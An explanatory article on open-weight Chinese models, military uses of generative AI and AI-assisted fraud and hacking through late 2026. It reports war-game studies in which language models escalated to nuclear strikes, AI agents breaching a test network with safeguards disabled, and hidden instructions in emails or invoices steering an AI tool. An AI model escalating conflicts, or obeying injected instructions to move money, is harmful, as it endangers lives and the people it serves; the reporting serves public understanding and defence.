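A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if relations with China worsen. But it has no guarantee of getting the next version, and a model that nobody updates is out of date within a year or so.

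### How far behind are the open models?

The strongest open models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is also roughly the gap between Chinese and US models. The table shows how many months open models took to match closed ones. The first four rows come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the last two from *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 benchmarks.

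| Test | Published | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | October 2025 | 3 |
| Overall index | May 2026 | 4 |
| Furniture assembly, judged from photos | September 2026 | 7 |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 |

By late 2026, the best open models were probably four to seven months behind overall. The larger gap on private tests suggests that public test scores overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for the questions. The comparison also leaves out the stronger models that US labs keep for internal use.

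Open models can stay the same number of months behind closed models while the gap in ability grows. In May, a four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, or two points a month. If closed models improved twice as fast, a four-month lag would correspond to 16 points.

For many jobs the lag no longer matters much. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. The day after its release in July, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in a popular ranking of how well models design web pages and other user interfaces, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

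### The distillation dispute

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of illicit distillation, or training their models on Claude's answers without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

In the original form of distillation, the new model (the student) learns to match all the probabilities that an existing model (the teacher) gives to the next token:

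loss = −Σ p_teacher(token) · ln p_student(token), summed over the vocabulary

A paying customer normally sees only the text a commercial model produces, so a company that wants to copy the model collects its answers and trains its own model on them.

If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of a training set of 15 trillion. That is too little to replace pretraining, but it could have helped a good deal in the later stages of training, where a small number of good examples can improve a model substantially. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, to turn small Qwen and Llama models into capable reasoners.

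Kotasthane and colleagues count distillation among the reasons Chinese models are cheap to train. Shao and Graylin credit better design, and USCC agrees that Chinese labs developed advances that are now industry standards. Both explanations can be right, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed because the companies don't publish their training data.

Defenders also say everyone copies. Shao and Graylin cite the investors David Sacks and David Friedberg, who point out that Google learned from Yahoo's search results. US labs trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking, which makes it awkward for them to complain, though it doesn't excuse fraudulent accounts. By August, according to Shao and Graylin, Anthropic was describing safety, rather than the theft of intellectual property, as its main concern about open models.

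### Censorship and security

Chinese chatbots avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, or repeat the official position on them. Some of this comes from filters in the company's app, which are not included when people download the model. The rest comes from training and is part of the weights. Retraining can reduce it, and in February 2025 the US search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained for this purpose. But people can correct only the biases they notice, and a slant in how a model summarizes news about Taiwan is harder to notice than a refusal to answer.

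The common worry that users' data will end up in China applies to the Chinese companies' own apps and APIs but, as Shao and Graylin say, not to a model that runs on a US company's computers.

Misuse is the more serious objection. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open models are not inherently less secure than closed ones. That may be true for a company that installs one carefully, but a developer can't block an attacker who has downloaded the weights, as it could if the attacker were using its closed model. If open models stay six or seven months behind closed ones in hacking skills, restrictions on closed models give defenders about half a year to prepare.

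### The response in the US and China

US companies have responded with their own open models, including GPT-OSS and Nemotron. In July 2026 the startup Thinking Machines released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters and a permissive license, according to Tunguz (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote a letter supporting open models that many other executives signed, though Anthropic did not. Nvidia benefits no matter who runs the models, because it sells them the chips.

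US policy is less consistent. The White House's 2025 AI plan supports open models, while the chip controls give Chinese companies another reason to release them. By August 2026, people in Washington were also debating restrictions on open models. Brookings argues that rules penalizing these models would give other countries the lead in the field. Hsu, of the Hudson Institute, wants US labs to also supply the software for running open models, because China is trying to pair its models with Huawei's chips.

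In China, the strategy looks less permanent than Chen's "no turning back" suggests. Some large companies never opened everything. ByteDance releases selected components and competes mainly through products such as its chatbot Doubao, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Alibaba gave away smaller models but withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model in September 2025. Moonshot, by contrast, released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026.

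The day after that release, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. Doing both will be difficult as the models get better at hacking. Meinhardt and colleagues had warned in 2025 that state support might not last. A company also has a commercial reason not to release its next model for download if most of its users pay someone else.

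## What do armed forces use generative AI for, and who decides?

A company that keeps its model's weights private can set conditions on how customers use the model, unlike the makers of open-weight models. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fought in court over the conditions on Claude. The entry on the new war room covers what the military wants such models for. MIT Technology Review writes that generative AI is advising commanders and changing how armed forces share intelligence, work with technology companies and make lethal decisions.

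### Detectors, matchmakers and language models

The older kind of military AI detects objects in images. The best-known American example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyze drone video. According to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, people labeled at least four million images of warships and other military objects to train it. Such a detector performs one fixed task, such as determining whether there is a tank in a picture and where.

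Other software matches targets with weapons. Breaking Defense (2025) describes the Joint Fires Network, which is meant to work out "who should shoot who?" across the whole Pacific in a war with China. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair 10 weapons with 10 targets, and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair 20 with 20. An algorithm can find a good pairing without trying them all, and it doesn't need a language model.

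A language model, by contrast, can summarize a hundred intelligence reports, rank a list of options or answer a question nobody expected. Its mistakes are also harder to find. An analyst can check a detector's result against the picture, but a summary that confuses two villages may read well, and the analyst can catch the error only by going back to the reports.

### From a radar image to a strike

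Suppose a satellite takes a radar image of a truck that may be a missile launcher. In the US systems, the information could travel roughly like this:

1. A detector marks the truck and gives the label "launcher" a probability of, say, 85%.
2. The Maven Smart System, the software in which the staff work, shows the truck on a map. It can combine the image with infrared readings, locations from intercepted communications and the list of places that US forces may not strike.
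3. A language model reads the reports on this truck and on other possible targets, and summarizes or ranks them.
4. A matching program proposes an aircraft or a missile battery.
5. Officers check the proposal, and a commander approves or rejects the strike.

The language model enters at the third step, and a person has to approve at the fifth. If the model receives only the detector's label, it can't catch the error when the launcher is really a fuel truck. Its summary may also omit the 85%, so the commander reads about a launcher when the detector reported only a probable one.

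The volume of targets makes checking harder. GZERO Media (2026) cites figures from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven. The system now takes in more than 179 data feeds, and adding language models raised the number of targets it could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets a day would require about 21 people working eight-hour shifts, while 5,000 would require about 104, or leave the original 21 with about two minutes per target.

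Processing a target doesn't mean striking it, and many of the 5,000 may never reach a commander. The military maintains that commanders always make the final call, but Manson says the ability to verify and cross-check is eroding. Both can be true, because a commander can make every decision without having time to question the information behind it.

### What is confirmed and what is only reported

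Officers speaking or writing under their own names mostly describe using generative AI for staff work. heise online's *AI in the US Military* reports that Major General Taylor, who serves with the United Nations Command in South Korea, uses chatbots for weekly reports, analyses and modelling decisions. Members of a brigade staff write for West Point's Modern War Institute that AI kept their planning documents consistent with one another. Their executive officer also had it write awkward questions for meetings, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. AI "took a back seat" when the staff developed the actual plans.

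The US Air Force has gone further and tested AI for drawing up military plans. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system had to build courses of action, the military term for alternative plans. Major General Robert Claude said that in an Air Force experiment that year, AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. The general added that not all of the AI's plans were workable, so the time needed to check them offsets some of the time saved.

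Most of what the public knows about AI's use in combat comes from reporters and outside analysts. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that US Central Command used Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Lawfare says only that Maven's software "reportedly" supported that campaign and the capture of Venezuela's president. Bateman and Manson (2026) call the Iran campaign the first full-scale AI war for the US, but Bateman says key details remain largely hidden, including which decisions the military is automating.

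The most sensitive use is ranking targets. An unnamed US defense official said the Pentagon might have chatbots prioritize possible strikes, with people vetting the results, according to daily.dev's *Defense official reveals how AI chatbots could be used for targeting decisions*. This practice is unconfirmed. The official's remark came while the US was under scrutiny for a missile strike on an Iranian girls' school that killed over 100 children. Public debate linked the two stories because of their timing, but the timing isn't evidence that AI picked the school.

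The evidence about Israel also depends heavily on anonymous sources. In March 2025 the Guardian and +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was building a model like ChatGPT from intercepted Palestinian conversations. Lavender, the Israeli system that became notorious in 2024, scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, but it is not generative AI.

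### Speed and what it buys

The military's case for AI begins with the "OODA loop", a theory from the Korean War that whichever side observes, orients, decides and acts faster will win. AI could also free people for other work. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report for a Georgetown University research center, Probasco (2024) found that about 20 people using Maven in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps could match a targeting cell of some 2,000 in the Iraq war. Breaking Defense suggests that automatically matching weapons to targets could reduce errors as well as delay. This is plausible because tired people make mistakes with long lists.

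Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) makes an extreme version of the argument, predicting that after 2030 any military that insists on keeping humans in the loop will lose. This is most convincing for missile defense, where a few seconds can decide the outcome. It is much weaker for a strike on a building, because the target won't move and there is time to consult someone else first.

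Critics doubt that faster targeting wins wars. Arquilla (2026), a defense scholar, argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that air power failed against Iran even with AI's help. A military can hit five times as many targets without achieving its war aims. In *The Pentagon Is Going "AI First"*, Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026) see the enthusiasm for AI partly as public relations for a larger budget. The Army War College's *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* is more favorable to the technology, but compares it to early tanks and aircraft, which needed new doctrine and extensive support, and says early claims of war-winning effects will probably mislead.

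At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This objection matters most for the question of who decides, because human approval is a safeguard only if the person sometimes refuses.

### Do people defer to the machine?

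Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could then change their first answer.

How much people relied on AI depended on how much they knew about it. Those with the least experience were slightly reluctant to follow it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those who knew more. The participants were ordinary members of the public with no lives at stake, so officers may behave differently. But armies that plan to give everyone a short course on AI could end up teaching skeptics just enough to make them trust the system too much.

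Reports about Lavender suggest what deference to AI might look like in war. Unnamed Israeli officers told +972 Magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person the system had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and called such systems tools for analysts. The check the officers described added little, but it doesn't prove automation bias, since they may have been following orders to work quickly.

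In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that commanders develop intuition through practice, and that officers who defer to AI will get less of that practice over time. They also warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which every headquarters uses the same model and none of them may notice what it misses. In war, an enemy may also be looking for what the model misses.

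The brigade staff's method seems a sensible way to reduce both risks, because people who have to answer the machine's questions still do the thinking instead of just approving a finished plan. Air University Press' *Human Machine War* includes a chapter by Kahn on combating automation bias in battlefield teams, so the people who train officers are at least familiar with the problem.

### Language models in war games

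The quality of the advice matters as much as how readily people follow it. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes games in which one language model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. On every turn, each country chose from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The team tested five models in three scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack and a start with no crisis.

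All five models escalated in some games, in ways that were hard to predict. Some built up arms even from the neutral start, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained as an assistant, gave the worst results. No army would sensibly use that version, and all five models are now several generations old.

Newer models did not play more peacefully. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, which is worrying because deadlines are normal in military use.

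People also do things in games that they would never do in office, so these figures don't show that the models are more warlike than people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the two directly. In the study, 214 national security experts played teams of advisers in a fictional crisis between the US and China, and language models simulated the same teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed on strategy but differed significantly in the individual actions they chose.

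Playing a president in a game is also a different task from summarizing reports. The games are most relevant to ranking options and drafting plans, and least relevant to Major General Taylor's weekly reports.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was willing to let the military use Claude for most things, but according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, it refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon demanded to be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The dispute ended a $200 million contract, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

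Anthropic's limits were narrower than the publicity suggests. During the negotiations, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked whether the company would oppose Claude's use in nuclear operations, for example to help shoot down incoming missiles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly said it would not (The Nation, 2026).

The courts disagreed about the punishment. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called its designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation". Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. It could not order other agencies to cut ties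 with Anthropic or forbid its own contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

Anthropic had also brought a narrower case in Washington, D.C. (Associated Press, *Judge*, 2026), which it lost on 25 September. The appeals court found "ample support" for the supply-chain label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The ruling upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, according to Reuters (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

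By then the military was already replacing Claude. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported in September that officials were also deploying versions of leading models tuned for military work.

OpenAI and xAI had signed agreements for classified use soon after the dispute broke out. The part of OpenAI's agreement that the company published allows all lawful purposes but bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the rules in force when the company signed it, so a later change to them wouldn't loosen the limit. The limit still comes from the government's own rules, whereas Anthropic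 wanted one that didn't depend on them.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that elected governments, not software companies, should decide how an army fights. But it also says the law is the only limit on its use of AI, and there is little law on military AI. The public also learns the terms of military AI contracts late. The Intercept had to sue for the records that Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* finds that industry leaders have a growing say in how the government buys, tests and oversees technology in which they have a financial stake.

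### Ukraine's battlefield data

In January 2026 Ukraine's defense ministry offered companies access to millions of data points from tens of thousands of drone flights, which AI companies can't easily produce themselves. Alpert (2026) writes in MIT Technology Review's *Data from drones in Ukraine is fueling a new Wild West marketplace* that more than 100 companies and the British government have gained access since then.

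The records include video and the operators' control inputs, so a model can learn how skilled pilots respond to what the drone sees. Like recordings of housework in many kitchens, they are valuable because they contain unusual situations that controlled tests leave out. Civilian developers can use them too. The arrangement quickly brings Ukraine money and partners.

US drones over Syria and Yemen also collected data that helped to develop military hardware, but far fewer companies had access to it. Alpert objects that nobody can trace where the Ukrainian data goes, that the people in it never consented, and that outside companies may take most of the profit. No authority regulates the trade. Alpert argues that a country fighting for its survival shouldn't have to write the rules alone, and wants the other governments and companies involved to help.

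### Rules on autonomous weapons

The laws of war already apply to AI. An attacker using it must still distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. In the US, the 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate".

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Countries discussed one in Geneva in November 2026, at the conference held every five years on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. More than 100 states wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the US, Russia and Israel are resisting binding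 controls.

The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, says that Russian objections defeated the push for a treaty mandate shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) cites a diplomat who blamed the obstacles on the military powers more generally.

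According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the compromise gives countries two years to propose rules, which could be binding or optional. Negotiators said this was better than nothing. But the next text will also need consensus, so the countries that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can block a treaty in 2028.

Even a strong treaty might not cover the systems in the magazine's entry. The talks concern weapons that attack without human intervention, but when a chatbot ranks targets, a person still approves them. An army could obey a ban on autonomous weapons and still have an officer approve targets from the chatbot's list at a rate of one every two minutes.

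## How much has AI added to fraud and hacking?

The main limits on criminals are the cost of an attack and the skill it takes, and AI reduces both. Contracts with AI companies and talks in Geneva don't restrain them. The magazine's entry on supercharged scams covers better phishing (messages that trick people into handing over money or passwords), cloned voices, and models that search software for security flaws.

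The list separates scams from deepfakes because scams have a different purpose, which Firth described to TechTarget as "crappy, low-level scamming of people for money". That description still fits much of the fraud but no longer fits the hacking, which changed a great deal between April and December.

### Why a cheaper attempt matters

A scam is worth trying when

p · G > c

where p is the chance of success, G the gain and c the cost of one attempt. If a scammer earns $1,000 per victim and spends $5 of labor on each tailored message, at least one recipient in 200 has to fall for it. If software does the same work for five cents, one in 20,000 is enough.

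The effect on the number of victims can be large, because there are usually far more unlikely victims than likely ones. Take a made-up population of three groups, again with a gain of $1,000 per victim:

| People | Chance of success | Victims if targeted | Profit at $5 an attempt | Profit at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $15,000 | $19,950 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | −$400,000 | $95,000 |
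| 10 million | 0.01% | 1,000 | −$49 million | $500,000 |

At $5, the scammer writes only to the first group, and 20 people lose money. At five cents, all three groups are profitable, and 1,120 people lose money, nearly all of whom the scammer would previously have left alone.

Real scammers would gain less than this, because ten million messages trigger spam filters and rival scammers write to the same people. Bulk spam was almost free before language models existed, so AI helps most with work that used to need a person, such as researching a target or keeping a conversation going. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2012 that some scam emails are implausible because conversations take up the scammer's time. An implausible email puts off everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer doesn't waste hours on people who will back out later. If a chatbot handles the replies,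 the scammer no longer has that reason to write implausible emails.

Some scam labor was already very cheap. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes scam compounds in Southeast Asia where trafficked people do the work. Chinese criminal gangs run most of the compounds and are adopting AI tools quickly. A compound that pays its workers little or nothing saves less by automating their work, though it still has to house and guard them. AI may make each worker more convincing.

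### Do people fall for AI-written messages?

In 2023 IBM's security team sent employees of a healthcare company two phishing emails, one written by its own experts and one by ChatGPT. 14% of recipients clicked on the human email and 11% on the AI email. But the experts normally needed about 16 hours to prepare such an email, while the AI email took five minutes. By the formula above, losing a fifth of the clicks hardly matters if the labor falls by a factor of nearly 200.

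A year later the AI had caught up. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, had an AI system look up 101 volunteers online and write each one a personal email. They compared four approaches:

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
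| AI, with a person making corrections | 56% |

The experiment shows that a personalized email works much better than generic spam, and that AI can produce one without human help. With about 25 people in each group, it can't show that AI and experts are equally good, because the true difference could easily be 20 percentage points in either direction. Clicking on a link is only the first step, and many people who click would stop before sending money. The models in both experiments are now old, so newer ones probably do at least as well.

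### Cloned voices

Voice-cloning software learns the characteristics of a voice from a recording and then speaks any text in that voice. In October 2026 Fortune's *Scams* page carried a story about scammers who cloned the voice of a woman's daughter to fake a kidnapping. A voice expert recommended that every family agree on a safe word, which works even if nobody can tell the cloned voice from the real one.

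Companies lose much larger sums. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. With that much at stake, the criminals could have afforded weeks of human work, so AI mattered here because it made the deception more convincing rather than cheaper.

It is hard to know how often criminals clone voices. Scammers were making fake kidnapping calls before voice cloning existed, and a frightened parent on a bad line may mistake a stranger's crying for their own child's, so some people who report a cloned voice may have heard a person acting.

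### What the loss figures leave open

Americans reported fraud losses of $12.5 billion in 2024, more than double the figure for 2021, according to C4ADS. The timing of the increase doesn't fit very well with AI as the cause. In Federal Trade Commission data, losses rose from about $5.8 billion in 2021 to $8.8 billion in 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. Nearly half of the three-year increase therefore came before chatbots could have had much effect.

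The FBI put losses from internet crime in 2025 at nearly $21 billion. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for about $893 million, or roughly 4%. The FBI's total for 2026 isn't due until spring 2027.

AI's actual share could be higher or lower than 4%. Victims usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote an email, so the figure leaves out many AI-assisted scams. It also includes some scams that would have worked without AI. To isolate AI's contribution, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would have lost money to an ordinary scam. The experiments come closer to answering that question, but they measure clicks by volunteers and employees, not dollars lost to criminals. Together, this evidence makes it likely that AI has increased fraud, but it doesn't establish by how much.

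### Models that search for flaws

The evidence about hacking is better, because researchers can give a model some software and test whether it can break in. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organizations, many of them responsible for important software, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Mozilla used it on Firefox and fixed 271 flaws in a single release. A few months earlier, a previous Claude model had found 22 in two weeks.

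A single flaw may not be enough to break into a modern browser, which has several layers of protection that attackers often have to combine flaws to get through. Still, a list of 271 flaws would be useful to any attacker who got it before Mozilla did, and Mythos was restricted so that defenders could search first.

By the autumn, models that paying customers could use were able to break into a whole simulated company. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test network called Zero Energy, modeled on a firm with sensitive research, which follows many of the usual recommendations for good security. Its designers did not plant a flaw for the models to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the results, for models with their safeguards against hacking switched off:

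| Model | Successful runs | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a twelfth failed for technical reasons) | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI spent five months building the network, and models solved it the first time anyone used it. At $168 an attempt, a criminal with a 1% chance of success would break even on average if each successful attack brought in $16,800, which makes many small companies viable targets.

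The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was monitoring the network or trying to remove the models from it, and a configuration mistake let them start with more internal access than AISI intended. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users. AISI nonetheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", presumably because better tools or larger budgets could improve them.

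### The attacks of autumn 2026

Most attackers that autumn did not need such skill. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), by staff at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers were using agent software that security professionals had written for authorized tests. The best-known tool, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission. Attackers run such tools on cheap open models or on commercial models they access through illegal resellers, and restricting Mythos prevents neither.

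According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses these tools exploited were new. The tools were faster, cheaper and more thorough than a person, and they learned from each failure immediately. They were also noisy, so a company that was paying attention could easily detect them, although later versions may be quieter.

Three weeks earlier, however, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the enormous number of flaws software makers were fixing, which included more than a thousand in Linux alone in one month. The two accounts can both be true if the autumn attacks mostly relied on old mistakes, such as a forgotten password or an unprotected connection, and not on the newly discovered flaws. If so, the discoveries that models like Mythos made possible had yet to do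 much of their potential damage.

On 5 December the FBI added a warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which dates the campaigns to at least October. It lists typical signs, including very fast decisions and the immediate use of any password the software finds. Some attackers hadn't even removed the word "artex" from the label that identifies their software to websites, so they can't all have been experts. The FBI used the term "super intelligence" because a Trump administration executive order requires agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", not because the tools outthink people (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI named no victims or culprits and didn't say how many attacks there had been.

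Japan does publish a count of personal data leaks, which companies there must report within three to five days of discovering them. Reports of unauthorized access stayed below 200 a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a figure of 303 for September, or about 10 a day. There were 830 in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day.

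That fivefold jump is the clearest sign of change in any official data, but the data don't record whether attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are thought to have involved it. One attack on a cloud provider can produce reports from many of its customers, so attacks may have risen less than reports. The total of 260 million affected people, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once, but it leaves out banks and telephone companies.

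News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* offers the popular explanation that AI removed the language barrier that used to protect Japanese companies. This makes sense for phishing, but it doesn't explain why reports jumped in October, since language models had been writing fluent Japanese for years. The spread of automated attack tools fits the timing better, but so would one large breach at a shared supplier.

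### The Binance theft

On 29 October hackers stole $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) attributes the theft to North Koreans and calls it the biggest hack in cryptocurrency's history. Binance says the thieves spent months getting into its systems through fake job interviews and a tampered tool for software developers (Slashdot, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool*, 2026). From engineers' computers, they then used one of the company's internal AI tools to reach the systems that control its wallets. The withdrawals went on for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

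Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, blamed AI, saying in an interview quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". The security executive Ori Segal disagreed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argued that the only new element was Binance's own AI and that the other steps needed no AI.

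The published details support Segal. North Korean hackers had stolen about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, also through a developer's computer and with no known help from AI. The thieves may have used AI to prepare the Binance interviews, but the theft the company describes could have happened without it. Zhao also had a reason to prefer an explanation that makes the theft sound harder to prevent. Roberts is more cautious than Zhao and writes that AI will soon make such attacks much worse.

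If Segal is right, the remedy is mostly to limit what a company's own AI tools can do. The FBI recommends that a tool that reads outside material, such as emails or invoices, be unable to make payments or change records unless a person confirms the action. Attackers can hide instructions in that material, and the tool may follow them. A cap on withdrawals would also have helped Binance. If the money left at a steady rate, stopping everything after half an hour would have kept the loss to about $800 million.

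### Can defenders keep up?

The most useful checks against fraud work no matter how convincing the message is. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most people who are tricked into transferring money, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to question an unusual payment. US phone companies add digital signatures to calls, which makes it harder to fake a caller's number but doesn't reveal who is speaking.

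Blocking payments probably won't be enough by itself. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt a hundredfold, banks would have to stop 99 of every 100 scams that would otherwise succeed to make marginal attempts unprofitable again. It may be easier to raise the costs that AI doesn't reduce, such as the price of the bank accounts in other people's names that scammers use to move the money. Closing the scam compounds would help too. Cambodia claims to have dismantled all its large ones, but Fortune notes that it has presented no evidence.

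For hacking, thoroughness is the attacker's main new advantage. Suppose a company has 1,000 services connected to the internet, and each has a 0.1% chance of containing a serious mistake. The chance that an attacker finds at least one is:

- checking 50 of them by hand: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%
- checking all 1,000 with software: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%
- checking all of them after the company has disconnected 900: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

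This is why the NCSC's first priority is to take things off the internet that don't need to be there. Next, it wants companies to install security updates within hours. Attackers can learn from an update what was wrong with the old version, and someone has already used a cheap open model to turn Firefox's published fixes into working attacks. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the agency expects a surge of urgent updates as AI finds more flaws. Installing them without testing is also risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

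NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) points out that defenders also can't just copy the attackers' methods. An attacking agent loses little if it fails 99 times and succeeds once, but a defending agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network once in 100 alarms does serious harm. The FBI advises letting software cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines automatically, then having people review what it did. This is a reasonable compromise because those steps are easy to reverse. Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because fully automated defenses aren't yet reliable.

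The NCSC's most reassuring claim is that ordinary good practice would have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen. That is plausible for easy-to-spot tools that exploit old mistakes. But the agency can only judge attacks that someone detected, and companies have ignored the same advice for years.

Zero Energy is a harder case for that claim, because the network followed much of the advice and two models still broke in every time. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) appeared a week after the reassuring post. In it, the agency said the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some UK companies' networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards, though it thought defenders could probably detect such attacks. It expects open models to reach a similar level during 2027, and their users will be able to remove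 the kind of safeguards that AISI had to switch off for its test.

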